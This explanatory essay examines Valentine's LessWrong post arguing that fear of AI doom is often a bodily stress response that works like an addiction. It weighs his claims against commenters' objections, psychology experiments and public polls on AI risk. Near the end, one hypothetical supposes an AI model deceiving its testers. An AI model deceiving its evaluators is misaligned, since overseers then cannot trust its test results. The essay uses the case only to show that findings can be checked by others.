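# Valentine's "Here's the exit": the argument that fear of AI doom is a stress response

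## The post, its author and LessWrong in 2022

The writer Valentine published "Here's the exit.", an essay about fear of artificial intelligence, on the forum LessWrong on 21 November 2022. He argued that much of the dread people feel about AI comes from old pain in the body, and that thinking about AI keeps them from feeling that pain. He wrote that people in this state should settle their bodies before trying to help with AI risk. He repeated several times that he was not calling the risk unreal, and wrote that the reasoning behind it "might very well be perfectly correct".

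Valentine is writing about the fear of AI doom and what people do while they feel it. Evidence that AI is dangerous therefore doesn't refute his argument, which also doesn't support the view that AI is harmless.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a public forum on reasoning and AI risk, in 2009. The people who gathered around it are known as rationalists because they try to reason more accurately. The forum's two subjects developed together. Anna Salamon, in *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020), recalls that Yudkowsky wrote the site's founding essays after thinking for a long time about AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. He had asked how a computer could form a "map" that matches the world, and then how he could do so himself. People who came to LessWrong to think more clearly were therefore likely to encounter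 an argument that the world might end.

"AI doom" means the expectation that advanced AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the alignment organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that building superhuman AI soon, with anything like present methods and understanding, "would be a death sentence". Valentine mentions two of the usual supporting arguments without disputing either. One is orthogonality, the thesis that a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so a very capable AI need not care about people. The other is the economic race to the bottom, in which each competitor gains by being a little less careful than the rest.

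### Valentine and CFAR

Valentine writes in his LessWrong profile that by 2012 he had been trying to save the world for about a decade. He joined the rationalists in 2011. In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), where he later revised his argument, he remembers the community as hopeful. Meetups were starting all over the world, and people talked of a movement of unusually sane and competent people who would raise the standard of thinking everywhere. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, put so much effort into training programmes that little research got done, and some large donors grew annoyed. So in 2012 Valentine and others set up a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), to run workshops on reasoning. He says that the workshops were great but the larger hope failed, and that CFAR knew how to gather impressive people but not how to produce them.

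Valentine's worst period was 2015 and 2016. He wrote in the 2022 essay that everything felt epic then, and even the way CFAR handled the garbage at its workshops seemed to bear on whether humanity would survive. The thrill alternated with despair. He did not know how to stop, and says he more or less had to break down to do it, coming close to suicide.

*Consider chilling out in 2028* includes a scene from about 2015, at a retreat for Circling, a group practice in which people pay close attention to their own and each other's feelings. Valentine was explaining to a facilitator how humanity ignored its real problems. The facilitator said that he didn't follow all of it but that Valentine seemed upset, and offered him a hug. Valentine began to cry. He still thinks his ideas that day were sensible, but he had also been upset without noticing it.

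He left CFAR in 2018. According to the profile, he concluded only in 2020 that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug", and he then tried to quit at once. He made this diagnosis about four years after the period it explains, so the best-documented case behind the essay is his own interpretation of remembered events, though it may still be correct.

### The mood of 2022

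Valentine wrote the post in 2022 because he saw more talk of AI on LessWrong and a stronger tone of doom, and he expected that some people could not cope with it.

The most prominent cause was Yudkowsky's post "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", published on April Fool's Day 2022. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that since survival was out of reach, people should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by the base-2 logarithm of the odds of survival, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that humanity survives. A project that raises this logarithm by one earns one bit of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 roughly doubles the odds and so earns about one bit, although both figures round to 0%. This gave people something to work for, whereas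 their work would have seemed to make no difference if measured as a plain percentage. Despite his choice of date and a closing exchange that teased readers about whether it was all a joke, Yudkowsky meant the pessimism seriously.

He did not recommend panic. He wrote that anyone who had to break down should do it in private or with a trusted friend, and he doubted that frightened people make more careful decisions. Valentine agreed with him on this. The disagreement was about whether writing of this kind left readers more frightened, even when its advice was calm.

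Other readers wanted to be honest about the odds without resigning themselves to death. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* replies with an analogy to the card game Magic, where a player in a bad position knows that most continuations lose but still plays for the few that win. In the same way, it(the post) argues, a person can face terrible odds and still want to win. In June Yudkowsky followed with a long list of reasons why alignment would probably fail, known as the "List of Lethalities". It did not affect everyone in the way Valentine feared. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes being "freaked out" by the list in 2022 and finding it convincing, but not doing much about it because it didn't feel that real. The feeling came only years later, with an incident at two AI companies that the post calls "the Hugging Face / OpenAI swarm thing".

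The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the largest funders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good through careful reasoning and shares many members with the rationalists. Some of his money had funded AI safety work. Valentine published his essay ten days later and cited FTX, without argument, as an example of what happens when people act from alarm, alarm one another, and become entangled on a large scale. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and fraud explains much of the collapse without Valentine's theory.

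### What Salamon had seen

Salamon, another CFAR founder, had written about her worries over what AI risk did to people before Valentine did, in a post on 16 January 2020. Over twelve years she had talked with "small hundreds" of people who were coming to take seriously the possibility that AI would transform everything. She guessed that this often disrupts a person more than losing a childhood religion does.

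She mostly describes disruption to small things. Someone who used to buy a hot cocoa now wonders whether buying one means they don't care. Another goes to the beach with friends as part of a plan to avoid burnout, and cannot get into the mood of hanging out. People drop mathematics or history because only work labelled "AI risk relevant" seems worth doing, or they feel that they are helping no one at a day job that used to teach them something. Some begin to wonder whether honesty still matters with so much at stake. Others stop trusting their own judgement, and reason that because the subject is so important, they should pick somebody at MIRI and assume that this person knows more about their career than they do.

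These reports are the closest thing to outside evidence for Valentine's picture of the community, but they are limited. Salamon met these people largely through her work, does not say how many people the idea left untroubled, and offers her conclusions as guesses. Still, she drew on many more cases than her own. Many people who told her that AI risk was "only abstract" to them burst into tears, or showed some other strong emotion, when she asked certain questions. This directly supports Valentine's argument, since it suggests that people can be more frightened than they know.

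Her explanation differs from Valentine's in that the distress begins when a person meets the idea, whereas in his account the pain is already there and attaches itself to the idea. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* she suggests that much of the disorientation over AI resembles that of new atheists, who sometimes doubt for a while that it is worth getting up in the morning because their reasons for doing so depended on God. Getting up is still worthwhile, but they have to find new reasons for it. She also blames the shock of facing death, one's own and that of everything one belongs to, and the harm done by teaching methods, including CFAR's, that weaken people's ordinary defences against strange claims.

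The two also differ over remedies. Salamon thought it helped to talk with people who had been through the same thing, and to go over why hobbies and honesty still matter when the stakes are high. She also did not want researchers to distance themselves from the subject, because she thought good scientific work often needs a gut-level picture of the problem.

### Bodily alarm and trauma

When a person perceives an immediate physical threat, the sympathetic nervous system prepares the body for exertion by speeding up the heart and breathing and raising blood pressure. This fight-or-flight response suits dangers that a burst of running or fighting can settle. The podcast episode *Understanding the "Flight" Response* explains that the response causes trouble today because the sensitivity that helps prey animals in the wild also sets it off in people when a situation is only uncomfortable. Valentine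 describes two built-in ways of releasing the energy of this response, activation and collapse, and he recognised his own thrill and despair in them. People have to develop a third way, a kind of self-holding, which infants lack.

The rest of his vocabulary comes from therapists who treat trauma through the body. Peter Levine, an American, holds that a threat a person could neither fight nor escape can leave the body partly mobilised long afterwards. His method has clients attend to physical sensations in small doses until the mobilisation subsides. Gabor Maté, a Canadian physician who worked for years with drug users in Vancouver, understands addiction as an attempt to soothe pain, often from childhood. Irene Lyon teaches exercises in the same tradition, and Valentine sent his readers to her free videos. "Trauma" here means pain that a person could not bear when it arose and that still sets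 off bodily alarm. This is much broader than the clinical diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder, which requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. If nearly everyone carries some trauma in the broader sense, finding it in a person who fears AI is weak evidence about where the fear came from.

### The argument in outline

Valentine wrote for people who wanted relief and said he had no interest in debating his framing. He never laid out his reasoning in steps, but it depends on four claims.

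1. Bodily alarm shows misperception. If a person's body mobilises over something that no action in the next few minutes could affect, the person is not perceiving the present situation accurately.
2. The alarm comes from an inner pain, and thoughts about AI cover it up. The person takes the feeling for a perception of the outside threat and goes on thinking about the threat, much as an alcoholic goes on drinking.
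3. A community spreads the pattern and rewards it. Valentine calls the shared preoccupation "the game". It runs on fight-or-flight energy, and to those inside it feels like plain truth-seeking.
4. The way out is to face the feeling first. Valentine calls this "getting sober", and he holds that people caught in the game cannot meaningfully help with the real problem until they have done it.

A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. A pounding heart may be useless against a slow danger even when the fear is accurate. Patient attention to the body might calm a frightened person whether the fear began in infancy or with recent news. A community can also make its members more anxious even if none of them is hiding an old trauma.

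The claim that people who work on AI from this state will make things worse matters much more. It follows only if the fear serves as a distraction and the distraction spoils the work. People have done excellent work out of vanity, grief and the wish to avoid going home, so Valentine needs a reason why fear of AI would spoil it. By 2025, in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, he was presenting the account of inner pain as a plausible example and saying he was unsure of the details.

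A listing of Valentine's posts stored in February 2025 shows the essay with 100 points, 178 comments and 5 reviews. Points are upvotes minus downvotes, weighted by each voter's standing on the site, and users write reviews in a yearly reassessment of older posts. Seven of the twenty posts listed scored higher, but only one drew more comments and none drew more reviews. Readers were sharply divided. Some recognised a state that had nearly ruined them and thanked Valentine for naming it, while others replied that they expected AI to kill everyone and had never felt such a state.

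## Does bodily alarm show that someone misjudges the danger?

Valentine first gives readers a test to run on themselves. He claims that anyone whose body is in emergency mode, when survival does not depend on acting within minutes, is "not perceiving reality accurately". Even faster breathing or a rise in blood pressure counts as emergency mode. A few lines later, he says more bluntly that people wringing their hands over AI are "hallucinating".

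Valentine means a bodily state here, not strong emotion in general. One commenter had the opposite worry, that their calm about AI might mean they didn't really believe in the danger. When they tried to picture the end of the world, they felt something closer to meditative sadness than to panic. Valentine answered that heart-wrenching grief concerned him much less than nervousness did.

Readers can take the test to mean that the alarm is useless, that the alarmed person has lost track of their immediate surroundings, or that the person overestimates the danger from AI.

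The claim that the alarm is useless is easy to defend, since nobody can outrun a technology that arrives over years. One commenter made this point in a deliberately boring version of the essay, saying that the emotional part of the brain keeps preparing the body for an immediate physical solution even when a problem has none, which does harm if it goes on too long. A reader who later reviewed the essay wished they had read this point sooner, because Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post had put them into full fight-or-flight for no purpose.

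Valentine makes the stronger claim that alarmed readers have not reconciled their thoughts with their physical situation, which is sitting and looking at a text. This is doubtful as a general rule. A visitor on a glass floor high above a street may have a pounding heart while knowing that the floor will hold. A patient waiting a week for a biopsy result may tremble without thinking that anything nearby is dangerous. Valentine could reply that the body does its own perceiving and has mistaken a thought for a predator. But then "misperceives" only means that the alarm doesn't suit the situation, and we can't infer anything from that about what the person believes.

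Valentine does not say that the alarm shows an error about AI, and he repeats his usual disclaimer soon after the test. Later he is less careful and tells readers in this state that they are "almost certainly not in a position to see the real thing clearly", and that AI looks like such a threat because they are clever and are projecting an "inner hell" onto the world. That is a claim about their judgement of the danger, and the bodily test can support it only with the further premise that alarm distorts such judgements.

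### The locked room

A commenter answered the test with a counterexample in which someone is locked in a room and will die of thirst in a few days. The door opens with a five-digit code, and each try takes one second. Trying all 100,000 codes would take about 28 hours, and finding the right one would take about 14 hours on average.

Suppose thirst kills the prisoner after 72 hours. The prisoner can waste the first 44 hours and still try every code. After that, each wasted minute leaves 60 of the 100,000 codes untried, which lowers the chance of escape by 0.06 percentage points. For nearly the whole time, the next few minutes have little effect on survival, even though it depends entirely on how the prisoner uses the time overall. By Valentine's test, a prisoner with a racing heart is out of touch with reality, though this prisoner understands the situation exactly.

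Another commenter, swarriner, defended the test by taking emergency mobilisation to mean what the body does when something is "coming to kill you with spear or claw". Being ready for an attack does not help anyone work through a list of codes. The prisoner needs resolute problem-solving, which panic would probably make harder.

Swarriner is probably right about panic, since someone with shaking hands mistypes digits and forgets which codes they have tried, although milder alarm may get the prisoner to the keypad. But Swarriner's point only defends the claim that alarm is useless. The counterexample succeeds against the claim that an alarmed person misperceives reality, because the prisoner is not mistaken about the door, the water or the odds.

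### Emergencies that last for years

AI differs from the locked room because nobody knows how long the code is or whether the keypad works. Anna Salamon argued that both kinds of ignorance matter in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), published four months before Valentine's essay. Skipping sleep may make sense for someone with five hours to fix a problem, but not for someone with a year. Salamon would not have been too surprised if the period of highest risk came within a couple of years, or after more than thirty. She also argued that people who don't know how to fix a problem should mostly protect their health, friendships, technical knowledge, and other general abilities, because they can't tell which they will need. Her advice overlaps with Valentine's, but it doesn't rely on the claim that anxious people are hallucinating.

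Valentine stated a version of his test in the comments under Salamon's post. Noosphere89 had complained that human machinery for emergencies is "entirely broken", because it evolved for dangers that last a few days at most, while the AI emergency may go on for years. Valentine disagreed and compared the machinery to walking. People can walk to see a friend half a mile away. They wouldn't walk across the country to see one, but they would walk to the computer to buy a plane ticket. In the same way, he argued, fight-or-flight is useful in a long emergency on the rare occasions when seconds or minutes matter. He concluded that someone who is freaking out over a longer period either hasn't taken in the whole situation or is "projecting an immediate threat" onto a situation that probably isn't threatening.

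Kaj_Sotala, another commenter, questioned the history, arguing that our ancestors did face long emergencies, such as a season of famine or the rise of a rival faction within a tribe. Noosphere89 partly conceded. The point does less damage to Valentine's argument, since a pounding heart helps with neither rationing grain nor aligning an AI. It does suggest that people had reason to evolve some way of worrying about slow dangers, and ordinary worry, which can keep a person storing food for months, may be part of it. A test that doesn't separate this worry from panic will wrongly count some useful fear as a mistake. One of Valentine's readers pointed out that a faster heartbeat proves little by itself, and asked for a dozen or so indicators that people could check against their own experience.

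### When the cause of a belief counts against it

Even if Valentine is right that old pain feeds the fear of AI, AI could be just as dangerous. Concluding otherwise from the fear's origin would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he found the ring structure of benzene after dozing off and seeing a snake seize its own tail. Chemists had better reasons than his dream to believe in the ring.

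C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for the related habit of explaining why someone is wrong without first showing that they are wrong. He named it after an imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver, who heard his mother dismiss his father's geometrical proof by telling him he said it because he was a man. Lewis also gave the example of a man who believes he has a large bank balance. Anyone who suspects him of wishful thinking has to check his sums first, and should look for a psychological explanation only if the sums are wrong. Valentine mostly avoids Bulverism because he doesn't say that the fear is mistaken. But his remark about projecting an inner hell comes close to it, since he explains why AI looks threatening without examining whether it is.

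Still, the origin of a belief can matter. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo. Someone who learns that they have taken the pill should stop relying on the belief until they have checked a history book. This is a debunking explanation, which is meant to show that people would hold a belief whether or not it were true by explaining why they hold it. Learning about the pill removes a reason for believing that Napoleon won, but gives no evidence about who did win.

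An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Half the members of a group respond to evidence, and they come to believe in AI doom 80% of the time if doom is coming and 20% of the time if it isn't. Learning that one of them believes in doom therefore multiplies the odds of doom by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The other half believe out of fear, 60% of the time in either case, so their belief isn't evidence either way. An outsider who can't tell which half a believer belongs to has to average the two. A member believes in doom with probability (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7 if it is coming and (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4 if it isn't, so the belief multiplies the odds by only 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. An outsider who started at 10% would move to about 16%, instead of the 31% that a factor of 4 would justify.

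A debunking explanation can weaken testimony a good deal, but only if the fear produces the belief. A person who read the arguments, found them convincing and then became frightened is still responding to evidence, however alarmed they are. Even on Valentine's theory, the opinions of believers who feel no alarm should keep their full weight, and several commenters who disagreed with him described themselves this way.

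The discount doesn't apply to the arguments either. Anyone who can follow the case for orthogonality can check it without knowing how anxious its author is. Salamon similarly thinks that when people pass on alarming messages in a hurry, listeners have reason to be on guard and to want an argument they can follow for themselves, but that this doesn't make any particular emergency false. In practice, though, the arguments can't be fully separated from the state of the people making them. Few people can check every step, and a figure such as a 90% chance of doom rests partly on judgement, which outsiders have to take on trust. Frightened people may also look harder for arguments on one side, so that a reader meets a skewed selection even if each argument is sound.

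### Calm has causes too

Psychological explanations can also be given for why some people aren't afraid. One commenter suggested that people deeply trust that the world is stable and find it hard to believe that it could change very much. In this commenter's experience, people who had been through psychosis, strong psychedelics or religious belief found it easier to take the full version of AI risk seriously, because their sense of reality had already broken once. The commenter acknowledged that such people are also more open to unusual beliefs that are false. But if trust in stability keeps someone calm whether or not AI is dangerous, their calm is as weak a guide to the danger as a frightened person's fear.

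Other people's calm can have the same effect. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported it, but only one in ten did when two other people in the room, who were working for the experimenters, ignored it. Katja Grace (2021), who studies the future of AI, thinks that social effects of this kind systematically dampen society's responses to risks. If the frightened half in the invented example were replaced with people who stay calm 60% of the time whatever is coming, the evidence that calm provides for safety would shrink from a factor of 4 to 1.75.

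This symmetry objection does not show that the two distortions are equally strong. Fear may well have been the stronger one on LessWrong in 2022, though probably not in most offices and parliaments. But anyone who uses psychology to argue against one side has to measure the distortions on both sides.

### Experiments on fear and judgement

Valentine's argument depends on the premise that alarm distorts people's judgement of danger, and some experiments support it. In a study published in 2001, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner asked students to write about things that made them afraid or angry, and then to estimate their own chances of experiencing good and bad events, compared with other students. The frightened students were more pessimistic than the angry ones. Because the writing task induced the emotions, the result shows that fear can affect estimates of dangers unrelated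 to its cause, which is the kind of spillover Valentine describes. The same pattern appeared among people who were fearful or angry by temperament.

A 2018 experiment by Neil Garrett, Tali Sharot and colleagues complicates the idea that bodily alarm shows misjudgment. People usually revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad. The researchers asked volunteers how likely they were to suffer misfortunes such as burglary, told them the true average rates, and asked again. Some volunteers expected to have to give a speech in front of judges. In this group the usual bias towards good news disappeared, and people who were more physically aroused, as measured by the sweat on their skin, took in bad news better. A second study found a similar pattern among firefighters on duty, whose stress varied naturally. Each study had only a few dozen participants.

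The experiments suggest that fear makes people more pessimistic and readier to accept bad news. Some fear may therefore make their estimates more accurate if they underestimate a danger when calm, but fear will make them less accurate if their calm estimates are already about right. The experiments can't show which case applies to AI, because nobody knows the average rate at which AI destroys civilisations. Both also studied short-lived fear in people judging everyday risks, whereas Valentine was writing about people who had spent years thinking about a single risk.

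### Anxious people and AI

If Valentine's account held for the general public, we would expect troubled people to take a darker view of AI. Guingrich and Graziano's *P(doom) versus AI optimism* (2025) tested something close to this. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that someone gives to an AI catastrophe. In June 2023 the researchers surveyed 402 US residents recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. One randomly chosen group talked with a chatbot for at least ten minutes before the survey. According to Hedrih's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (2026), people who scored higher on neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel bad, and on loneliness had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact, while people with better social skills and higher self-esteem had more favourable ones.

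This is the direction Valentine would predict, but it is weak support. The personality questionnaire had only ten items, two for each trait, and the finding concerns general opinions of AI's impact, which could reflect worries about jobs or misinformation. Lonely and anxious people may also give gloomier answers about many things. In *Attitudes towards AI* (2024), Stein and colleagues set out to test the same link with neuroticism, partly because earlier work had found that neurotic people find androids eerier. Later researchers instead cite the study's findings that agreeable people and younger people liked AI more, and that people inclined to conspiracy beliefs liked it less.

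Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, surveyed 159 Americans about the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. People who feared it more also expected worse consequences from it, with a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers modeled the fear as the cause of the expectation, but their data fit the opposite order just as well, since people tend to fear what they expect to be bad. The measure of fear also included agreement with the statement that AI will surpass human intelligence "and become uncontrollable", which is partly a prediction, so some of the correlation may come from asking about the same belief twice.

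Matthew Billet and colleagues studied belief in the end of the world more generally and found it widespread in North America, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. They built a questionnaire and, PsyPost reports, gave it to 1,409 American adults. It has separate scores for how soon people expect the end, whether humans or a divine power will cause it, how much control they feel they have over it, and whether they think it will be good or bad. Because a person can expect the end soon and look forward to it, a high estimate of doom can't be used to measure dread.

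### Why polls disagree

Researchers have reported both that most Americans reject the idea of AI doom and that most think it likely. Some of the difference comes from whom they asked and when, but much comes from what they asked. Guingrich and Graziano asked paid volunteers to respond to statements of worry. In 2023, the polling firm YouGov asked a much larger sample how concerned they were about AI ending the human race, while Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked about risk to society, and YouGov (2026) asked about good and bad effects.

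| Survey | When | US adults | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | June 2023 | 402 | Agree or disagree with worries such as AI taking over the world | Most disagreed |
| YouGov | 2023 | 20,810 | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | October 2025 | 2,519 | How risky is AI for society? | 48.6% very or extremely risky |
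| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 | How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| YouGov | March 2026 | National poll | What effects will AI have on society? | 47% negative, 16% positive |

The 53% figure is the most striking, but it needs careful interpretation. Only 20% chose "very likely". The question covered any time in the future, and the published results have no "not sure" column, although most other questions in the poll do. In the same set of predictions, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. These add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have called both likely, and those two views are hard to hold firmly at once. Many people were probably expressing unease about AI, or finding each prediction plausible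 as they came to it, rather than reporting a settled forecast.

People answer differently when asked to compare dangers. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 adult citizens picked up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. The phrase "end of the world" is also unclear. Billet told DW that some people use it to mean human extinction, others the collapse of civilisation or its transformation, sometimes into a utopia, and others the physical destruction of the planet. YouGov also found that concern about AI ending the human race rose during 2025.

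These findings can't settle what drives AI researchers or LessWrong readers. Most people in a national sample have never studied the arguments about alignment, so temperament can strongly affect their answers. It might matter less among people who have studied the arguments for years, or more if anxious people are the ones who stay with the subject. In their small sample, Coelho and colleagues found that people who could program expected somewhat less harm from the singularity than people who couldn't, so results for the public may not apply to technical people.

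Following the same LessWrong readers over time would give better evidence, by showing whether their estimates of the danger fall as their bodies calm down. For now there are only single cases, and the clearest ones count against the idea that fear sustains the belief. Valentine got out of his own terror and still calls the problem real. One commenter who had lived in much the same state thought the essay's advice would have been tremendously good for them, but still thinks AI may kill everyone.

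## The claim that thinking about AI works like an addiction, and the proposed way out

Fear may keep people thinking about AI doom late at night even if it isn't why they believe in it. Valentine argues that they keep thinking about it because doing so dulls a pain. He set out the steps most clearly in a comment to Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, who had objected to the essay.

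In Valentine's account, a person has a pain inside and a mental routine with the instruction "Distract from the pain." The routine can't get rid of the pain, so the person projects it outward and mistakes every glimpse of it for a feeling about something in the world. For the people Valentine has in mind, that something is AI. They respond by estimating how many years are left, comparing research plans and arguing over who needs persuading. This strategising absorbs them enough to make the feeling bearable. But it doesn't remove the cause, so the feeling returns, and each round makes strategising more of a reflex.

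Valentine calls this an addiction and says he doesn't mean it only as an analogy. Alcohol can numb a drinker's feelings of inadequacy without resolving them. Among rationalists, he writes, the preferred drug is "disembodiment via intense thinking". The habit becomes destructive when the person needs more and more of it just to keep from feeling worse. AI seems well suited to this, since someone who reads about alignment to escape dread will usually find new reasons for dread. He doesn't object to strategising itself, and an hour spent modelling AI progress may be useful work for some people even if others use it to numb their feelings.

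The cycle includes both activation, in which the person rushes to think of something, and collapse into despair, so deciding that humanity is doomed is not a way out. Someone who stops strategising goes through withdrawal, in which the sensation gets stronger and they still feel pulled to escape it in the old way. Unlike an alcoholic, who can pour the bottles away, they can't get rid of what they are addicted to, because it is their own thinking.

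### What lies under the thinking

Valentine's main reason for thinking the pain is inside the person is that people react so differently to the same news. After a mass shooting, some people are sad and others fall apart, and he attributes the difference to hidden pain that the news activates. People do react this differently, but differences in temperament and in how close the event comes to their own lives could also explain it.

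One commenter knew two people in a similar spiral over the environment, and thought they had anxiety or panic attacks. They felt terrible although their lives were going well and concluded that the planet must be the reason, so they never thought of talking to a friend or seeing a doctor. Another commenter had worried about nuclear war and environmental collapse long before AI was a serious worry, and over a decade or two traced this to a fear of dying. In both stories, as in Valentine's, people blame a threat to the world for distress that has another source. Neither story includes an old wound, so the mechanism could work even if he is wrong about where the pain comes from.

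Psychologists have tested whether thinking can numb a feeling. In 1990 Thomas Borkovec and Senqi Hu asked people who feared public speaking to worry, think of something neutral or relax before they imagined giving a speech. Those who had worried showed the smallest heart-rate response. Borkovec concluded that worry, which consists mostly of words, shields people from the physical side of fear and becomes a habit for that reason. This is very close to Valentine's idea that thought works like a drug. Sandra Llera and Michelle Newman later found that worrying upset people immediately, so their distress had less room to rise further. They think chronic worriers stay tense to avoid getting bad news while in a good mood. If they are right, strategising about AI is more a way to prepare for distress than to numb it.

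A commenter doubted that addiction needs an intolerable sensation, arguing that about a billion people are addicted to caffeine just because they drink coffee regularly. Valentine answered that biology explains why a body adapts to caffeine, but not why someone who has cleared the coffee out of the house finds an excuse to visit Starbucks. In his view, that person has decided that being tired is unacceptable. He said he had gone through caffeine withdrawal several times while letting himself feel all the misery, and that the temptation had dissolved. The commenter replied that most people could give up coffee for a good enough reason, so "unpleasant" would be a better word than "intolerable".

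The commenter has the stronger argument. If every feeling that people act to avoid counts as intolerable, then eating lunch to avoid hunger is an addiction. Psychiatrists diagnose addiction from signs such as craving, loss of control and carrying on despite harm, and they don't require a hidden pain. Someone could show all these signs with AI news out of habit alone. Limiting the news might then help them more than searching for a hidden pain.

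### The way out

Valentine's way out is to stop avoiding the sensation. When thoughts about AI come up, the person notices them, pauses, and pays attention to the sensations in their body for a breath or a few seconds. They might notice that they are looking at a screen and can feel their feet. Then they carry on with what they were doing, and do the same when the thoughts return. They don't have to argue with the thoughts. Valentine also warns against trying to uncover the underlying fear all at once, because many people go blank when they look for it. He tried to quit cold turkey, but he advises others to work slowly, kindly and in small doses.

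One reader complained that this wasn't much of an exit. Apart from the exercise, the essay offered little more than a link to a trauma teacher's videos. The reader compared this to texting an alcoholic friend the address of Alcoholics Anonymous. Valentine had also invited readers to write to him if the videos didn't suit them.

Another asked what he meant by "sober". They worried that the easiest way to follow his advice would be to drift back to the common belief that the world can't change very much. They argued that ordinary good sense works well in familiar conditions, which may not include advanced AI. Valentine said he didn't mean that. He considers a person sober once the fight-or-flight energy has settled and they no longer need the thoughts as a distraction, and he said they can then think usefully about frightening things. Until then he wouldn't trust their judgement even in calm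 moments, just as he wouldn't ask an alcoholic between drinks whether to have another.

By Valentine's definition, a sober person can think about AI without the alarm, while someone who is only avoiding the subject can't. But avoidance sometimes works well enough. One AI researcher used to read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about threats to humanity's survival, before bed. He slept badly and didn't connect the two until his girlfriend did. He stopped reading it, slept fine, and still works on AI. A LessWrong commenter was terrified of death and the eventual end of the universe from about age five to ten, and got past it mostly by becoming able to choose not to think about it. Years later they started trying to do something about it. On Valentine's theory, we would expect the untreated fear to keep controlling their life, but by their own account it didn't.

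### Readers who recognised themselves and readers who didn't

Some readers thought the description was exactly right. One had been spiralling in 2018 and believed they had escaped by luck. Another had come to the rationalist community at a vulnerable time and suffered severe distress centred on its ideas. This reader didn't blame rationalist culture for the distress, but thought the ideas could tip someone already in agony into a psychotic breakdown.

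A third commenter said they had spent a lot of time thinking about AI strategy as a form of escapism, and that being able to stop was a key step towards progress on the problem. This is the best support in the comments for Valentine's view that the habit spoils the work. But the commenter's way of stopping differed from Valentine's, as they rarely examined the feeling directly. Instead, they became more secure socially and set themselves hard rules, which they compared to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast rather than making peace with the sirens.

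Other readers said they didn't have the inner state the essay describes. One wrote that the description didn't match their experience, "Not even a little", and that they still expected AI to wipe out humanity. A second agreed and said they didn't even like stories about averting disaster, would much rather build new things, and were disappointed in reality for not cooperating. Valentine replied that the essay wasn't written for them, and probably not for most people on the site. One reader wished they had been able to work out sooner that it wasn't meant for them.

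Valentine told readers that their dread wasn't really about the outside world and warned that the mind hides its fear. A reader who looked inside and found no fear could therefore take its absence as a further symptom. Several commenters accused him of the typical mind fallacy, the mistake of assuming that other people's minds work like one's own. He conceded much of the point in his reply. The concession also makes his theory more credible, because once it allows for people who believe in AI doom calmly, it can be wrong about a particular person.

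A critic objected that the same diagnosis would fit any strong interest, so that a Red Sox fan could be told to admit an addiction to suffering and sober up. Valentine can answer that he is describing people whose bodies go into alarm, which excludes most fans. But that description also fits the parent of a seriously ill child, who may lie awake researching treatments to hold off a terror that is plainly about the child.

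### Does the work have to wait?

Ngo agreed with much of the essay. He thought that deep fear often leads to bad decisions, and paying attention to his own body had even helped him with his annoyance at the post. He disliked the all-or-nothing framing, in which a person is either drunk or sober. He expected that almost all good work in history had come from people who were still partway through sorting out their emotions. He thought this was truer of concrete research than of high-level strategy, which he felt rationalists spent far too much time on anyway. He warned that "do the trauma processing first" could itself spread as a harmful meme, because it puts one consideration ahead of everything else.

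Valentine said this wasn't his claim. He agreed that people can do good work while they gradually come to terms with their feelings, and he doubted that healing every trauma was a coherent goal. But he saw "basically no point" in someone working on AI risk unless they dissolved the one structure in which pain drives their thinking, or learned to notice it starting and reliably keep it from guiding them. He thought most people would find the second option harder. Ngo edited his comment to note the correction and said he also disagreed with the narrower claim.

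Valentine considered the narrower claim almost a tautology, since a person who can't see through an illusion can't consciously take part in reality. But people don't need to understand their motives to get something right. If a terrified researcher finds that an AI model deceives its testers, a colleague who isn't afraid can rerun the tests and get the same result. Valentine told Ngo that everything people caught in the illusion do will be "at least partly" in service to distraction, so the other part could still be useful. His criticism applies more to strategy, because strategy depends on judgements that colleagues can't easily check, and he and Ngo have similar views on this.

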